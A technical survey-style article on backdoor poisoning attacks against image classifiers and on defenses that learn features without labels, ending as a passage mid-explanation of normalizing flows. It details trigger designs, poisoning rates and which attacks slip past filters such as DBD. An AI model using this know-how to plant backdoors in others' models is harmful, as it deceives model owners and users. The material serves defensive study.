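# Self-supervised and generative learning as defenses against backdoors in image classifiers

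## Backdoor attacks, and the points at which a defender can act

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one class from a fixed list, such as frog, truck or stop sign. A *backdoor* is hidden behavior that makes the classifier return a class an attacker has chosen, the *target class*, whenever the picture contains a particular change, the *trigger*. The trigger may be a small patch, a faint overlay or a slight bending of the whole image. On pictures without the trigger, the classifier works about as well as a normal one, so its owner can use it for a long time without noticing the backdoor.

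The standard demonstration is *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which trained a detector of U.S. traffic signs on data that included stop signs mislabeled as speed-limit signs, each with a sticker the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the sticker, the detector averaged 89.3% accuracy on ordinary signs, against 90.0% for one trained on clean data, but it classified about 90% of stop signs with the sticker as speed-limit signs. When the researchers put a real Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, the detector classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Testing on held-out photographs would not have revealed the backdoor, because the user's test set does not contain the attacker's sticker.

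Gu and colleagues assumed an attacker who does the training, such as a cloud service that a customer pays to train the network. An attacker can succeed with much less access. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), Chen, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows nothing about the network or the rest of the training data and can only add a few labeled pictures. They attacked a face recognition system with around 600,000 training images. Five added pictures were enough to make it accept one particular face as somebody else's. With 57 added pictures of faces in purple sunglasses, it accepted more than 90% of faces wearing those sunglasses as the person the attacker had chosen. Most research on defending image classifiers now assumes this weaker attacker, who can alter only the training data.

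### One poisoned training set

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 for training (5,000 per class) and 10,000 for testing. An attacker might pick "airplane" as the target class and a tiny square in the upper left corner as the trigger. The attacker stamps the square onto 5,000 training pictures from other classes, such as frogs, trucks and cats, and changes their labels to "airplane". The *poisoning rate*, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered, is 10%. The training set now has 10,000 pictures labeled "airplane", of which half are real airplanes without the square and half are other things with it.

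In a *poisoned-label attack*, the attacker adds triggers to images and changes their labels to the target class. If the attacker relabels frogs as airplanes, for example, anyone who looks through the airplane images will find the frogs. A *clean-label attack* avoids this by altering only images that already belong to the target class, so every label stays correct.

Ordinary supervised training adjusts a network until its outputs match the labels. The training set contains more than four thousand frogs labeled "frog" and several hundred labeled "airplane", and only the stamped square separates the two groups. Every picture with the square is labeled "airplane", and learning to detect the square is far easier than memorizing the odd labels one by one. Machine learning researchers call this a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the thing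 the label names. A modern network has more than enough capacity to learn the shortcut and still learn what airplanes look like.

The shortcut leaves traces in the network. In a digit classifier that Gu and colleagues backdoored, some filters in the first layer responded specifically to the trigger. In their traffic-sign network, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the sticker was present. In *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2022) poisoned CIFAR-10, trained one network with the labels and another without them, and plotted the images in each network's *feature space*, the space of the vectors that a network computes from images. The poisoned images formed a cluster of their own in the network trained with labels, but lay among clean images of their true class in the one trained without labels, so that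 stamped frogs were near clean frogs. Two-dimensional plots of this kind distort distances, but most defenses that use self-supervised learning start from this contrast.

### The two numbers in every results table

Researchers score both attacks and defenses with two percentages. *Clean accuracy* (ACC) is the share of test images without a trigger that the classifier gets right. *Attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of triggered test images that it puts in the target class. The attacker wants a high ASR, but also a high ACC, because people are unlikely to deploy a classifier that performs badly. The defender wants a high ACC and an ASR near zero.

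*Seal Your Backdoor with Variational Defense* (Sabolić, Grcić and Šegvić, 2025) reports an ACC of 94.2 and an ASR of 98.3 for an undefended network trained on CIFAR-10, after an attack that overlays a faint cartoon. The network classifies 94.2% of ordinary test images correctly, against 95.0% for the same network trained on unpoisoned data, so an owner who checks only the ACC sees a drop of less than one point. When the attacker lays the cartoon over test pictures of frogs and trucks, the network classifies 98.3% of them as airplanes.

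The low end of the ASR scale needs some care. A network with no backdoor at all, and 95% accuracy, still errs on one image in twenty. If those errors spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, about 0.6% of frogs and trucks end up as airplanes anyway. A difference between an ASR of 0.2% and one of 0.8% therefore says little about which defense is better. (Evaluators also have to leave real airplanes out of the triggered test images, or every good classifier would start at about 10%.)

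### The attacks that researchers test against

Papers on defenses use roughly the same handful of attacks, and their names recur in every table of results.

*BadNets* is the patch attack just described. On CIFAR-10 the patch is usually a 2×2-pixel square. An attentive person can spot it, but an attacker can also stick it on a physical object.

*Blend*, from Chen and colleagues, mixes a second picture into the whole image at low strength. The CIFAR-10 tests use a Hello Kitty cartoon at a mixing ratio of 0.1, so each pixel is 90% original and 10% cartoon. The attack succeeds more often with a stronger overlay, so the attacker can keep the overlay faint in the training data, where someone might inspect it, and make it stronger at test time.

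Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, proposed a trigger that only moves an image's pixels, using the same small, smooth warp for every image. People who tried to tell warped images from clean ones were wrong 28% of the time, compared with under 8% for four earlier attacks. In the original version, the attacker also controls training and adds images with random warps and correct labels, so that the network reacts only to the chosen warp. Benchmarks for defenses tend to leave out this part of the attack. Sabolić, Grubišić and Šegvić (2024), in *Backdoor Defense through Self-Supervised and Generative Learning*, follow earlier groups in using the warp only to prepare poisoned images in advance, so such results apply to a weaker attacker than the one Nguyen and Tran had in mind.

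*ISSBA* (invisible sample-specific backdoor attack) uses a different trigger for each image. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) trained a network to hide a short string in a picture as invisible noise that depends on the picture. Many earlier defenses search for a single pattern that turns any image into the target class, but ISSBA has no such pattern.

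The *Frequency* attack (Wang et al., 2022) works in the frequency domain, which represents an image as a sum of coarse and fine waves instead of a grid of pixels. Sabolić et al. (2025) classify it as an invisible attack.

The *label-consistent* attack (*LC*), by Turner and colleagues, is the clean-label attack that appears most often. The attacker takes real images of airplanes, applies a computed disturbance that makes them hard for a network to recognize, and then adds the trigger. In the usual CIFAR-10 version, the trigger is a small grid pattern in each corner. The network learns to rely on this pattern because the airplane has become harder to use for predicting the label. Huang and colleagues note that clean-label attacks are often weaker than poisoned-label ones and sometimes fail to create a backdoor.

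In an *all-to-all* attack, the trigger shifts every image to the next class, so a stamped 3 is classified as a 4 and a stamped 4 as a 5. The network has to recognize both the image's content and the trigger to do this. In the digit classifier of Gu and colleagues, the shift worked on more than 99% of stamped digits. A defense that looks for one class containing many poisoned images wrongly assumes that the attack has a single target class.

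*Adap-Patch* and *Adap-Blend*, by Qi and colleagues, are patch and overlay attacks designed to keep poisoned images from forming the separate cluster in feature space that many defenses look for. They use a low poisoning rate, and this design makes them somewhat less successful.

The table shows how well these attacks work on CIFAR-10 without a defense. The ISSBA figures come from the 2024 paper by Sabolić and colleagues, and the rest come from the 2025 one. Both papers used a ResNet-18 network.

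| Attack | Poisoned images, of 50,000 | ACC (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 95.0 | – |
| BadNets | 5,000 | 94.9 | 100 |
| Blend | 5,000 | 94.2 | 98.3 |
| WaNet | 5,000 | 94.3 | 98.0 |
| ISSBA | 5,000 | 94.5 | 100 |
| Frequency | 5,000 | 94.9 | 100 |
| LC | 1,250 | 94.9 | 99.9 |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 5,000 | 92.2 | 91.5 |
| Adap-Patch | 500 | 95.2 | 80.9 |
| Adap-Blend | 500 | 95.0 | 64.9 |

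Only the all-to-all attack lowers the network's accuracy by more than a percentage point. The 10% poisoning rate is a benchmark convention, and it is high, since a real attacker would rather alter fewer images. How much a lower rate weakens the attack depends on the trigger. At 1%, the 2024 paper reports an ASR of nearly 100% for BadNets, 94.5% for Blend and 60% for WaNet. At 0.1%, which is fifty images, BadNets still reaches 99% and is the only tested attack that works.

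### Learning that does not start from the labels

In *self-supervised learning*, a network learns from images without labels by solving a task built from the images themselves. One common task makes two randomly cropped and recolored copies of each photograph. A contrastive loss then trains the network to give copies of the same photograph similar feature vectors and copies of different photographs dissimilar ones. Another task hides part of an image and trains the network to fill it in. These tasks serve only to train the *encoder*, the part of the network that turns an image into a vector of features. If training goes well, images of frogs lie near each other in the encoder's feature space. To get a classifier, one still has to attach class names to the features.

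A *generative model* is a model of how data are distributed. Some generative models score how likely a sample is, some produce new samples, and some do both. The data can be images or the feature vectors that an encoder has computed from them. Sabolić and colleagues chose features in 2024 because models of raw pixels sometimes rate strange images as very likely. With one model per class, a stamped frog labeled "airplane" should stand out because the frog model also assigns it a high likelihood. *Diffusion models* learn to turn noise into images by removing the noise in small steps. A defender can pass a suspect image through one to try to remove the square while keeping the frog, a procedure called *purification*.

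Both tools exploit the attacker's need to keep the image recognizable, so that a frog stamped with a square still looks like a frog to anyone who inspects the data. Only the labels connect the square with airplanes, so a model that learns from image content without labels is unlikely to learn the connection. Sabolić and colleagues tested this for one patch trigger, BadNets, and found that it moved CIFAR-10 images only minimally in a self-supervised feature space, leaving them far closer to their original class than to the target class. Huang and colleagues point out that the random cropping and recoloring in self-supervised training also damages many triggers before the network can learn them.

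Learning features without labels gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the model, but the model is still far from immune. The poisoned labels return when a classifier is trained on those features with the dataset's labels. An attacker who expects self-supervised training can also design a trigger for it.

The argument fits clean-label attacks poorly. The altered images in LC really are airplanes, so their labels match their content, and the attacker perturbs them strongly. Researchers disagree about where such images end up. In Huang and colleagues' plots they lie near other images of their true class, but Sabolić and colleagues, in both papers, found them pushed away from all the clean images. If the second finding holds generally, a defender can catch LC images as outliers, using a different test from the one that catches stamped frogs.

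### What the defender has in hand

Nguyen and Tran classify defenses by whether they act during training, on the finished model, or at test time, while Huang and colleagues group them by technique into five families. The choice of defense depends mostly on what the defender can access.

A defender who holds the training data and controls the training has the most options, since the backdoor does not exist yet. They can find poisoned images and remove or relabel them, or change the training so that the model never learns the shortcut. A company that buys a finished model can do none of this, but if it has the weights, it can search for patterns that act like triggers and then retrain the model to ignore them, or prune the neurons involved. According to the 2025 paper by Sabolić and colleagues, these defenses all require a small set of images that the defender knows to be clean, which is not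 always available.

A defender with only query access can send images to a model and see its predictions but cannot inspect or change the model, so the defense has to work on the images. Purification does this, and so does an older test called STRIP. As Li and colleagues describe it, the defender superimposes various other pictures on a suspect image and checks whether the prediction changes. If the prediction stays the same whatever picture is added, a trigger is probably forcing it. Li and colleagues argue that STRIP works only when the same trigger is used for all images, an assumption that ISSBA violates.

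Many people now build classifiers on an encoder that someone else trained, and training on their own clean data does not protect them from a backdoor in that encoder. Gu and colleagues retrained the final layers of their backdoored U.S. sign network on clean Swedish signs. The new network classified 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6% of those with the trigger. Self-supervised encoders are also vulnerable. In the BadEncoder attack, which *The "Beatrix'' Resurrections* (2022) covers, the attacker fine-tunes a clean encoder so that any classifier built on it inherits the backdoor. The defender then has to examine the encoder before trusting its features.

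| What the defender holds | Kind of defense it allows | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The training data, with control of training | Find poisoned images and remove, relabel or regenerate them; train in a way that keeps the shortcut from forming | Costs at least one full training run |
| A finished model, with its weights | Search for candidate triggers; prune or retrain the model | Usually needs some images known to be clean |
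| Query access only | Purify each image before sending it; reject images whose predictions look forced | The backdoor stays in the model |
| A downloaded encoder | Test the encoder for a backdoor, or repair it, before building on it | Clean labels and images for the new task do not remove an inherited backdoor |

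## Learning features without labels before training the classifier

A defender who controls training can withhold the labels until the network has learned features from the images. Decoupling-based defense (DBD), which Huang and colleagues presented at ICLR 2022, works this way, and later papers routinely use it as a baseline. It assumes the usual attacker, who can alter only the training data, and needs no images known to be clean.

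DBD splits the network into an encoder, which is nearly all of it, and a small classifier that turns the encoder's features into class scores. Training runs in three stages:

1. Remove every label and train the encoder on the images alone.
2. Freeze the encoder, so that it no longer changes, and train the small classifier on its features with all the labels, including the attacker's. Then rank the training images by how well their labels fit, and keep the labels of the better half.
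3. Unfreeze the encoder and fine-tune the whole network on all the images, with labels for the better half only.

### Training the encoder

For the encoder, Huang and colleagues used SimCLR, a popular contrastive method, which flips and blurs the two copies of each photograph as well as cropping and recoloring them. If copies $i$ and $j$ in a batch come from the same photograph, the loss for that pair is

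$$\mathcal{L}_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

The vector $z_i$ contains the features that the network computes for copy $i$. The function sim is the cosine similarity of two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The temperature $\tau$ is a fixed positive number, and smaller values make the loss more sensitive to differences in similarity. The sum runs over all the other copies in the batch, including $j$. The fraction is therefore the share of the sum that comes from the correct partner, $j$, and the loss is small when that share is close to 1.

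For example, a batch might contain only two photographs, a frog and a truck, both stamped with the attacker's square. With $\tau = 0.5$, if the two frog copies have a similarity of 0.9 and the first frog copy has similarities of 0.1 and 0 with the two truck copies, the three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 1. The second frog copy's share is 6.05/8.27, or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the encoder instead reacts mostly to the square, so that all three similarities are 0.9, the share drops to a third and the loss rises to 1.10. Training therefore pushes the encoder away from treating stamped frogs and stamped trucks as alike, whereas supervised training on the attacker's labels pulls them together.

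In principle, the square can still help the encoder. Huang and colleagues used batches of 512 images, so at a poisoning rate of 5% about 26 images in each batch carry the square. An encoder that detects it can distinguish a stamped frog from the roughly 486 images without it, which makes the frog's other copy easier to pick out. But this helps only if the square survives in both copies, and a random crop often cuts off the corner that contains it.

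### Sorting the images by loss

With the encoder frozen, the small classifier trains for 10 epochs (passes through the data) on all the labeled images. A stamped frog labeled "airplane" has features like those of thousands of frogs labeled "frog". The classifier can hardly predict "airplane" for it without misclassifying the other frogs, so the loss on the stamped image stays high. Machine learning researchers have long studied mistaken labels, or label noise, and DBD uses a loss function from that research.

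The ordinary loss, cross-entropy, is $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the image's label. Its drawback here is that the images with the worst-fitting labels pull hardest on the classifier, and many of those are the poisoned ones. Symmetric cross-entropy (SCE) adds a term in which prediction and label trade places. With the weights that Huang and colleagues used, it comes to

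$$\ell = -0.1 \log p + C(1-p)$$

where $C$ is a positive constant that stands in for $-\log 0$, which would be infinite.

In an example with $C$ set to 4, the classifier gives "airplane" a probability of 0.02 for a stamped frog with that label and 0.5 for a real airplane. An image's pull is the rate at which its loss falls as the classifier raises its score for "airplane". Under ordinary cross-entropy, the pulls are 0.98 for the frog and 0.50 for the airplane. Under SCE they are about 0.18 and 1.05, so the airplane's pull is about six times the frog's. The classifier therefore fits the plausible labels, while images with implausible labels keep their high loss. In a BadNets test at a 20% poisoning rate, Huang and colleagues found a much wider gap between the losses of poisoned and clean images with SCE than with cross-entropy. Two other losses designed for label noise worked about as well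 in the full defense, so the exact formula doesn't seem to matter much.

DBD then keeps the labels of the 50% of training images with the lowest loss. On CIFAR-10 with 2,500 poisoned images, it deliberately discards the labels of about 22,500 clean images in order to remove nearly all the poisoned ones. Among the 25,000 images whose labels DBD kept, Huang and colleagues counted 8 poisoned ones for BadNets, 6 for Blend, 38 for WaNet and 13 for LC. Spectral Signatures, an older filter that relies on features learned with the labels, left 2,067 of the 2,500 Blend images among the 35,000 it kept, and a network trained on those 35,000 had an ASR of 99%.

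The low count for LC is misleading, however. The target class in these tests was cats, and LC altered 1,250 of the 5,000 cat images. When Huang and colleagues ranked the images labeled "cat" by loss, the 2,250 with the highest loss included about 730 altered ones, compared with about 560 expected by chance. The other 520 or so had lower losses, yet only 13 ended up in the half that DBD kept, probably because cats are hard to classify on CIFAR-10 and generally have high losses, which led DBD to drop most cat labels, genuine or not. More altered images might have passed if the attacker had picked an easier class.

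### Fine-tuning with half of the labels

If training stopped here, the result would be mediocre. With a frozen encoder and SCE, Huang and colleagues measured an ACC of about 82% on CIFAR-10 and an ASR between 5% and 7%, depending on the attack. Retraining only the small classifier on the credible half lowered the ASR further, to between 1.4% and 5.9%, but accuracy fell below 79% because this step left out half of the images.

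The last stage returns those images to training without their labels, using MixMatch, a semi-supervised method that learns from labeled and unlabeled images together. MixMatch assigns each unlabeled image a label based on the network's own predictions. It then blends random pairs of images, along with their labels, and trains the network on the blends. The loss is the cross-entropy on the labeled part plus a weight (15 on CIFAR-10) times the squared difference between predictions and assigned labels on the unlabeled part. If this works, a frog image stamped with a square is labeled "frog" and becomes an ordinary training example.

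Fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 takes 190 epochs. After each one, DBD recomputes all the losses and selects a new credible half, so the network's own losses determine which labels are used to train it next.

### Results and cost

Huang and colleagues tested DBD on CIFAR-10, on 30 classes from ImageNet (a large collection of web photographs) and on 30 people from the face collection VGGFace2. They poisoned 5% of the training images, or 2.5% for LC.

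| Data | Attack | ACC, no defense (%) | ASR, no defense (%) | ACC, DBD (%) | ASR, DBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets | 94.9 | 100 | 92.4 | 1.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Blend | 94.1 | 98.3 | 92.2 | 1.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | WaNet | 94.3 | 98.6 | 91.2 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | LC | 94.9 | 99.3 | 89.7 | 0.0 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | BadNets | 80.2 | 90.5 | 81.0 | 0.3 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | Blend | 82.1 | 95.6 | 81.6 | 0.2 |
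| ImageNet, 30 classes | WaNet | 81.0 | 96.2 | 82.1 | 0.3 |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | BadNets | 91.5 | 88.1 | 89.7 | 0.2 |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | Blend | 93.4 | 98.9 | 93.3 | 0.1 |
| VGGFace2, 30 people | WaNet | 91.4 | 98.8 | 89.3 | 0.0 |

These success rates are very low. Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a trigger from a finished model and trains the model to ignore it, left WaNet with a 98.5% success rate on CIFAR-10 even with a supply of clean images. Huang and colleagues' defense does lose some accuracy. They put the loss at under 2 points for poisoned-label attacks, but their CIFAR-10 results show losses of 2.0 to 3.1 points, and 5.2 for LC. Accuracy hardly fell on the ImageNet classes.

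DBD also remained effective when Huang and colleagues moved or resized the BadNets square, and at poisoning rates up to 20%. They then tried an adaptive attack in which the attacker has the whole clean dataset and knows the network's design. The attacker trains an encoder and computes a trigger as large as the picture that makes poisoned images cluster in that encoder's feature space. This attack reached an ASR of 99.7% without a defense and 1.0% against DBD. They suspect that the trigger was fitted to the attacker's encoder and lost its effect on a newly trained one. The attack tested only the encoder stage, since the attacker made no attempt to get poisoned images past the loss ranking.

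The defense is slow. Huang and colleagues estimate that SimCLR takes about four times as much computation as standard supervised training, the small classifier about 0.6 times as much and MixMatch about twice as much. SimCLR training often runs for 1,000 epochs, but they found that 100 were enough to keep the defense effective, since the encoder only has to be free of the trigger at this point and fine-tuning improves it later. Sabolić and colleagues also used 100 epochs in 2024 and saw no substantial effect from the reduction. They measured 5.4 hours for DBD on CIFAR-10 with an RTX 2080 Ti graphics card, compared with 12.7 hours in an earlier measurement they quote, which used 1,000 epochs on the same type of card.

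### Missing labels or damaged triggers?

The encoder may stay clean because it is trained without the attacker's labels, or because strong augmentation, such as random cropping and recoloring, damages the trigger. The difference matters because if the protection comes mostly from augmentation, an attacker can look for a trigger that survives cropping and blurring.

Huang and colleagues' ablations, experiments that remove one part of a method at a time, do not settle this. In the most relevant one, they replaced the SimCLR encoder with one trained on the labels and left the rest of DBD as it was. The ASR rose to between 98.4% and 100% on all four attacks, so the loss ranking fails if the features already contain the backdoor. But supervised training also uses milder augmentation, only random crops and flips, so the experiment changed both the use of labels and the augmentation. They also replaced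 SimCLR with two other self-supervised methods, MoCo-v2 and BYOL, and the ASR stayed at or below 1.3%. Both methods use heavy augmentation, as SimCLR does, so this result does not separate the two factors either. BYOL does not push different photographs apart, so DBD does not need that part of the SimCLR loss.

*Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, a 2023 workshop paper by Pal, Wang and colleagues, provides some evidence on augmentation by itself. In self-training, a teacher network learns from a small labeled set and then labels a larger unlabeled one. A student network learns from the teacher's most confident labels and becomes the next teacher, and the cycle repeats. The labeled set was a fifth of CIFAR-10, with 10% of it poisoned, and the first teacher had an ASR of 100%.

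In a pilot experiment, training the student only on clean unlabeled images reduced the attack success rate (ASR) to 0.8%. When 10% of the unlabeled images carried the trigger, the ASR returned to 100%. The backdoored teacher labeled those images as the target class, so the student learned the backdoor even without the original labels.

Pal and colleagues then looked for augmentations that stop a backdoored network from reacting to the trigger. They applied some thirty kinds and combinations to triggered test images, and the results varied so much between attacks that no single augmentation worked against all of them. The most promising was to crop out half of the image, enlarge it and flip it upside down. They had the teacher look at the labeled images in this form when assigning new labels, and ran the whole procedure again:

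| Trigger | Share of unlabeled images poisoned | ASR, plain self-training (%) | ASR, with augmentation (%) | ACC, with augmentation (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gray patch | 10% | 100 | 75.0 | 70.5 |
| Colored patch | 10% | 100 | 50.9 | 70.4 |
| Gray patch | 1% | 100 | 2.4 | 73.4 |
| Colored patch | 1% | 100 | 5.0 | 71.5 |
| Clean-label | 25% of the target class | 98.6 | 44.9 | 73.4 |

The first teacher's ACC was about 82%, so the method lowers accuracy by about ten points and still fails against heavy poisoning. With all of CIFAR-10 as the labeled set and 500,000 further images as the unlabeled set, the ASR was between 14% and 21%, and accuracy again fell by about ten points.

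Pal and colleagues also tried adding self-supervised features. They trained a SimCLR encoder on all the images, grouped the features of the labeled ones into ten clusters and gave each cluster its most common label. In the first round of self-training, each image took the label of its nearest cluster instead of the teacher's prediction. A frog image with the trigger is therefore labeled "frog" if its nearest cluster has that label, even if the attacker gave the image a different one. Against the gray patch, this gave an ASR of 0.9% and an ACC of 72%. They tested only that one attack and call the result preliminary. It suggests that augmentation needs to be combined with features learned without labels, but SimCLR also uses augmentation, so this experiment doesn't separate the two effects either.

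A classifier trained on poisoned labels can also acquire a backdoor when the encoder is clean, though Huang and colleagues wrote that it could not. In 2025 Sabolić and colleagues tested this with DINOv2, an encoder that Meta had trained without labels on a huge collection of other images, without the attacker's trigger. They trained logistic regression, a very simple classifier, on its frozen features with all the poisoned labels. BadNets reached an ASR of 5.2% on CIFAR-10 but 66.6% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with a hundred classes. The features evidently contained enough information about the patch for a simple classifier to use it. With DBD's filtering on the same features, the ASR on CIFAR-100 fell to 6.7%, so much of the protection there comes from the filtering.

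### Attacks that get past the filter

Sabolić and colleagues ran DBD's official code against attacks that its designers had not tried. The ISSBA row comes from their 2024 paper and the others from the 2025 one. (For BadNets, Blend, WaNet and LC on CIFAR-10, both papers give DBD exactly the scores in Huang and colleagues' original tables, although the poisoning rate for three of the four had doubled. They probably copied these scores, which should not count as an independent confirmation.)

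| Data | Attack | ASR, no defense (%) | ASR, DBD (%) | ACC, DBD (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ISSBA | 100 | 0.5 | 83.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadNets, all-to-all | 91.5 | 0.6 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Patch | 80.9 | 1.8 | 92.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | Adap-Blend | 64.9 | 99.9 | 90.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Frequency | 100 | 2.6 | 92.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Frequency | 100 | 100 | 64.1 |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | Frequency | 93.3 | 0.4 | 88.8 |
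| CIFAR-10 | SIG (clean-label) | 98.0 | 100 | 91.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CLBA (clean-label) | 80.0 | 87.6 | 91.5 |

DBD defends well against several of these attacks, including the all-to-all attack. But under Adap-Blend, the defended network is far more vulnerable than an undefended one, and its accuracy of 90.1% does not reveal this.

The design of the attack may explain this result, though the explanation is inferred from how the procedure works, and nobody has confirmed it by counting the images that passed the filter. Adap-Blend poisons 1% of the training set and adds the trigger to another 1% without changing the labels. These "cover images" teach the network that the trigger does not always mean "airplane". In ordinary training this weakens the backdoor, which is one reason the undefended ASR is only 65%.

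Suppose a few of the 500 poisoned images get into the credible half, perhaps because the overlay makes their features resemble an airplane's. Fine-tuning now updates the whole network, so the network can begin to learn the trigger from them. The loss then falls on other images with the trigger and the label "airplane", and the next selection admits more of them. Meanwhile, the loss rises on a cover image, such as a frog with the trigger and the label "frog", and the image loses its label. The filter would then be discarding labels that counteract the backdoor while keeping more of the poisoned ones. MixMatch would strengthen the backdoor further by guessing "airplane" for unlabeled images with the trigger. This feedback loop would explain an ASR above the undefended level.

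Two other results are consistent with this account. Huang and colleagues warn that if DBD keeps too large a share of the labels, the labeled set will include poisoned images and fine-tuning will recreate the backdoor. And on frozen DINOv2 features, which the poisoned data cannot have influenced, DBD had an ASR of 20.5% under Adap-Blend, compared with 15.5% for logistic regression on all the labels, so the filtering did not help there. Yet Sabolić and colleagues found that Adap-Blend images stay close to their true class in a self-supervised feature space, and their density-based filter cut the ASR to 0.2%. The features contained the information needed to find the poisoned images, but ranking by loss did not use it.

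The failure on CIFAR-100 must have a somewhat different cause, since the Frequency attack has no cover images. Each class there has only 500 clean training images, so at a poisoning rate of 10% the target class contains about ten poisoned images for every clean one. This ratio cannot be the whole explanation, because DBD kept the ASR of BadNets, Blend and WaNet below 0.5% under the same conditions. A pattern spread over the whole image in the frequency domain may survive cropping better than a corner patch does, and leave a trace in the features. If it does, the classifier will learn the target class mostly from images with this trace and give them a low loss, so the filter will keep them. When DBD used DINOv2 features, the same attack had an ASR of 0.0%, which suggests that the encoder trained on the poisoned images is part of the problem.

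Clean-label attacks are harder to detect by loss because they leave every label correct, so there is no mismatch between label and content to raise it. These attacks include SIG, which overlays a faint wave pattern on images of the target class, and the newer CLBA. Sabolić and colleagues found that such images drift away from the clean ones in feature space, but this need not raise their loss. If the images in a separate cluster are all labeled "airplane", a classifier can easily learn to assign that label to the cluster. LC may be the exception because its perturbation makes each image resemble another class to the network, which is how Huang and colleagues explain their success against it.

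## Finding poisoned images by modeling each class separately

DBD's filter missed Adap-Blend's poisoned images even though they lay near their true classes in feature space. A more direct filter checks the features. If an image labeled "airplane" lies among images of frogs, its label is probably wrong, whatever a classifier's loss on it.

### Comparing an image's label with its neighbors' labels

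Wang, Karami and colleagues (2022), in *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning*, proposed a simple version of this check. They train a SimCLR encoder on the poisoned images, then find the most common label among each image's nearest neighbors in feature space. If it differs from the image's own label, they reject the image. They set the number of neighbors to half the size of a class (2,500 on CIFAR-10) because smaller numbers filtered less accurately. They also tried an "energy" rule, which compares the image with all the images of each class and picks the most similar class. The two rules gave similar results, and combining them did not improve on either.

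Their case for ignoring the labels rests on a short calculation. Suppose a linear classifier scores class $c$ as $w_c \cdot x$ and gets every training image right by a margin of at least $\tau$. For a frog $x$ with the trigger $\Delta$ and the label "airplane", this means

$$(w_{\text{airplane}} - w_{\text{frog}}) \cdot (x + \Delta) \geq \tau$$

If the classifier also recognizes the unstamped frog by the same margin, then $(w_{\text{frog}} - w_{\text{airplane}}) \cdot x \geq \tau$. Adding the two inequalities gives

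$$(w_{\text{airplane}} - w_{\text{frog}}) \cdot \Delta \geq 2\tau$$

Even a faint trigger has to shift the scores toward "airplane" by at least twice the margin. The first inequality comes only from the attacker's label. An encoder trained without labels doesn't have to satisfy it, so a faint trigger should barely change an image's features.

With 1,000 BadNets images in CIFAR-10, the neighbor vote rejected 96.8% of them and kept 89% of the clean images. That left 32 poisoned images in the training set, and a classifier trained on the remaining images still had an ASR of 68.9%.

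Wang and colleagues therefore put some rejected images back with new labels. They find the most common class among a rejected image's neighbors and measure confidence as the share of neighbors in that class. If this confidence exceeds the 80th percentile for accepted images, the rejected image gets that class as its label. A frog image stamped with the trigger is relabeled "frog" and a stamped truck "truck", so the classifier trains on images that pair the trigger with several correct labels. Relabeling these images and removing the other rejected ones lowered the ASR to 4.2%, with an ACC of 92.4%. Relabeling without the removal left the ASR at 79.8%.

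The choice of encoder also mattered. With SimCLR replaced by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and reconstruct them, the filter kept only 22% of the clean images and accuracy fell to 51%. Like SimCLR, an autoencoder uses no labels, but its features evidently don't group images by class well enough.

Across four attacks, the two rules left ASRs between 1.3% and 4.9%, somewhat worse than DBD's 0.7% to 1.5% in the same tests. But when Wang and colleagues increased the number of poisoned images in one of these attacks, which adds a faint chessboard pattern, DBD's ASR rose to nearly 100% while their method's stayed low. They suspect that DBD entered the kind of feedback loop described above for Adap-Blend, whereas their own method filters only once.

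The method has two weaknesses. The filter discards about a tenth of the clean images even when nobody has poisoned the data, which reduced accuracy on unpoisoned CIFAR-10 from 94.5% to 91.7%. An attacker who knows the defense can also train a similar encoder and compute a patch that moves stamped images toward the target class in that encoder's feature space. With a 3×3 patch, the ASR was 9.1% against the neighbor vote and 7.1% against the energy rule. With an 11×11 patch, which covers 12% of a CIFAR-10 image, the rates rose to 33.4% and 37.9%. Wang and colleagues describe their method as robust to these attacks, but that overstates the result, since the larger patch still works on at least a third of stamped images.

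### Fitting a density to each class

A vote among neighbors always assigns an image to some class, even if the image resembles none of them. Density models can flag such an image because its density can be low under every class. Sabolić and colleagues based a defense on this property in their 2024 paper and called it GSSD, for generative self-supervised defense. Like DBD, it needs no images known to be clean. It trains a SimCLR encoder for 100 epochs, then fits a separate generative model to the features of all the images with each label. On CIFAR-10 that means ten models, and the "airplane" model is fitted to both real airplanes and stamped frogs labeled as airplanes.

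The models are *normalizing flows*. A flow is an invertible function $g$ that turns a feature vector $z$ into another vector $u = g(z)$ of the same length. Training shapes $g$ so that the outputs follow a standard bell curve in every dimension. The density of the original vector then follows from the change-of-variables formula:

$$p(z) = p(u)\left|\det\frac{\partial u}{\partial z}\right|$$

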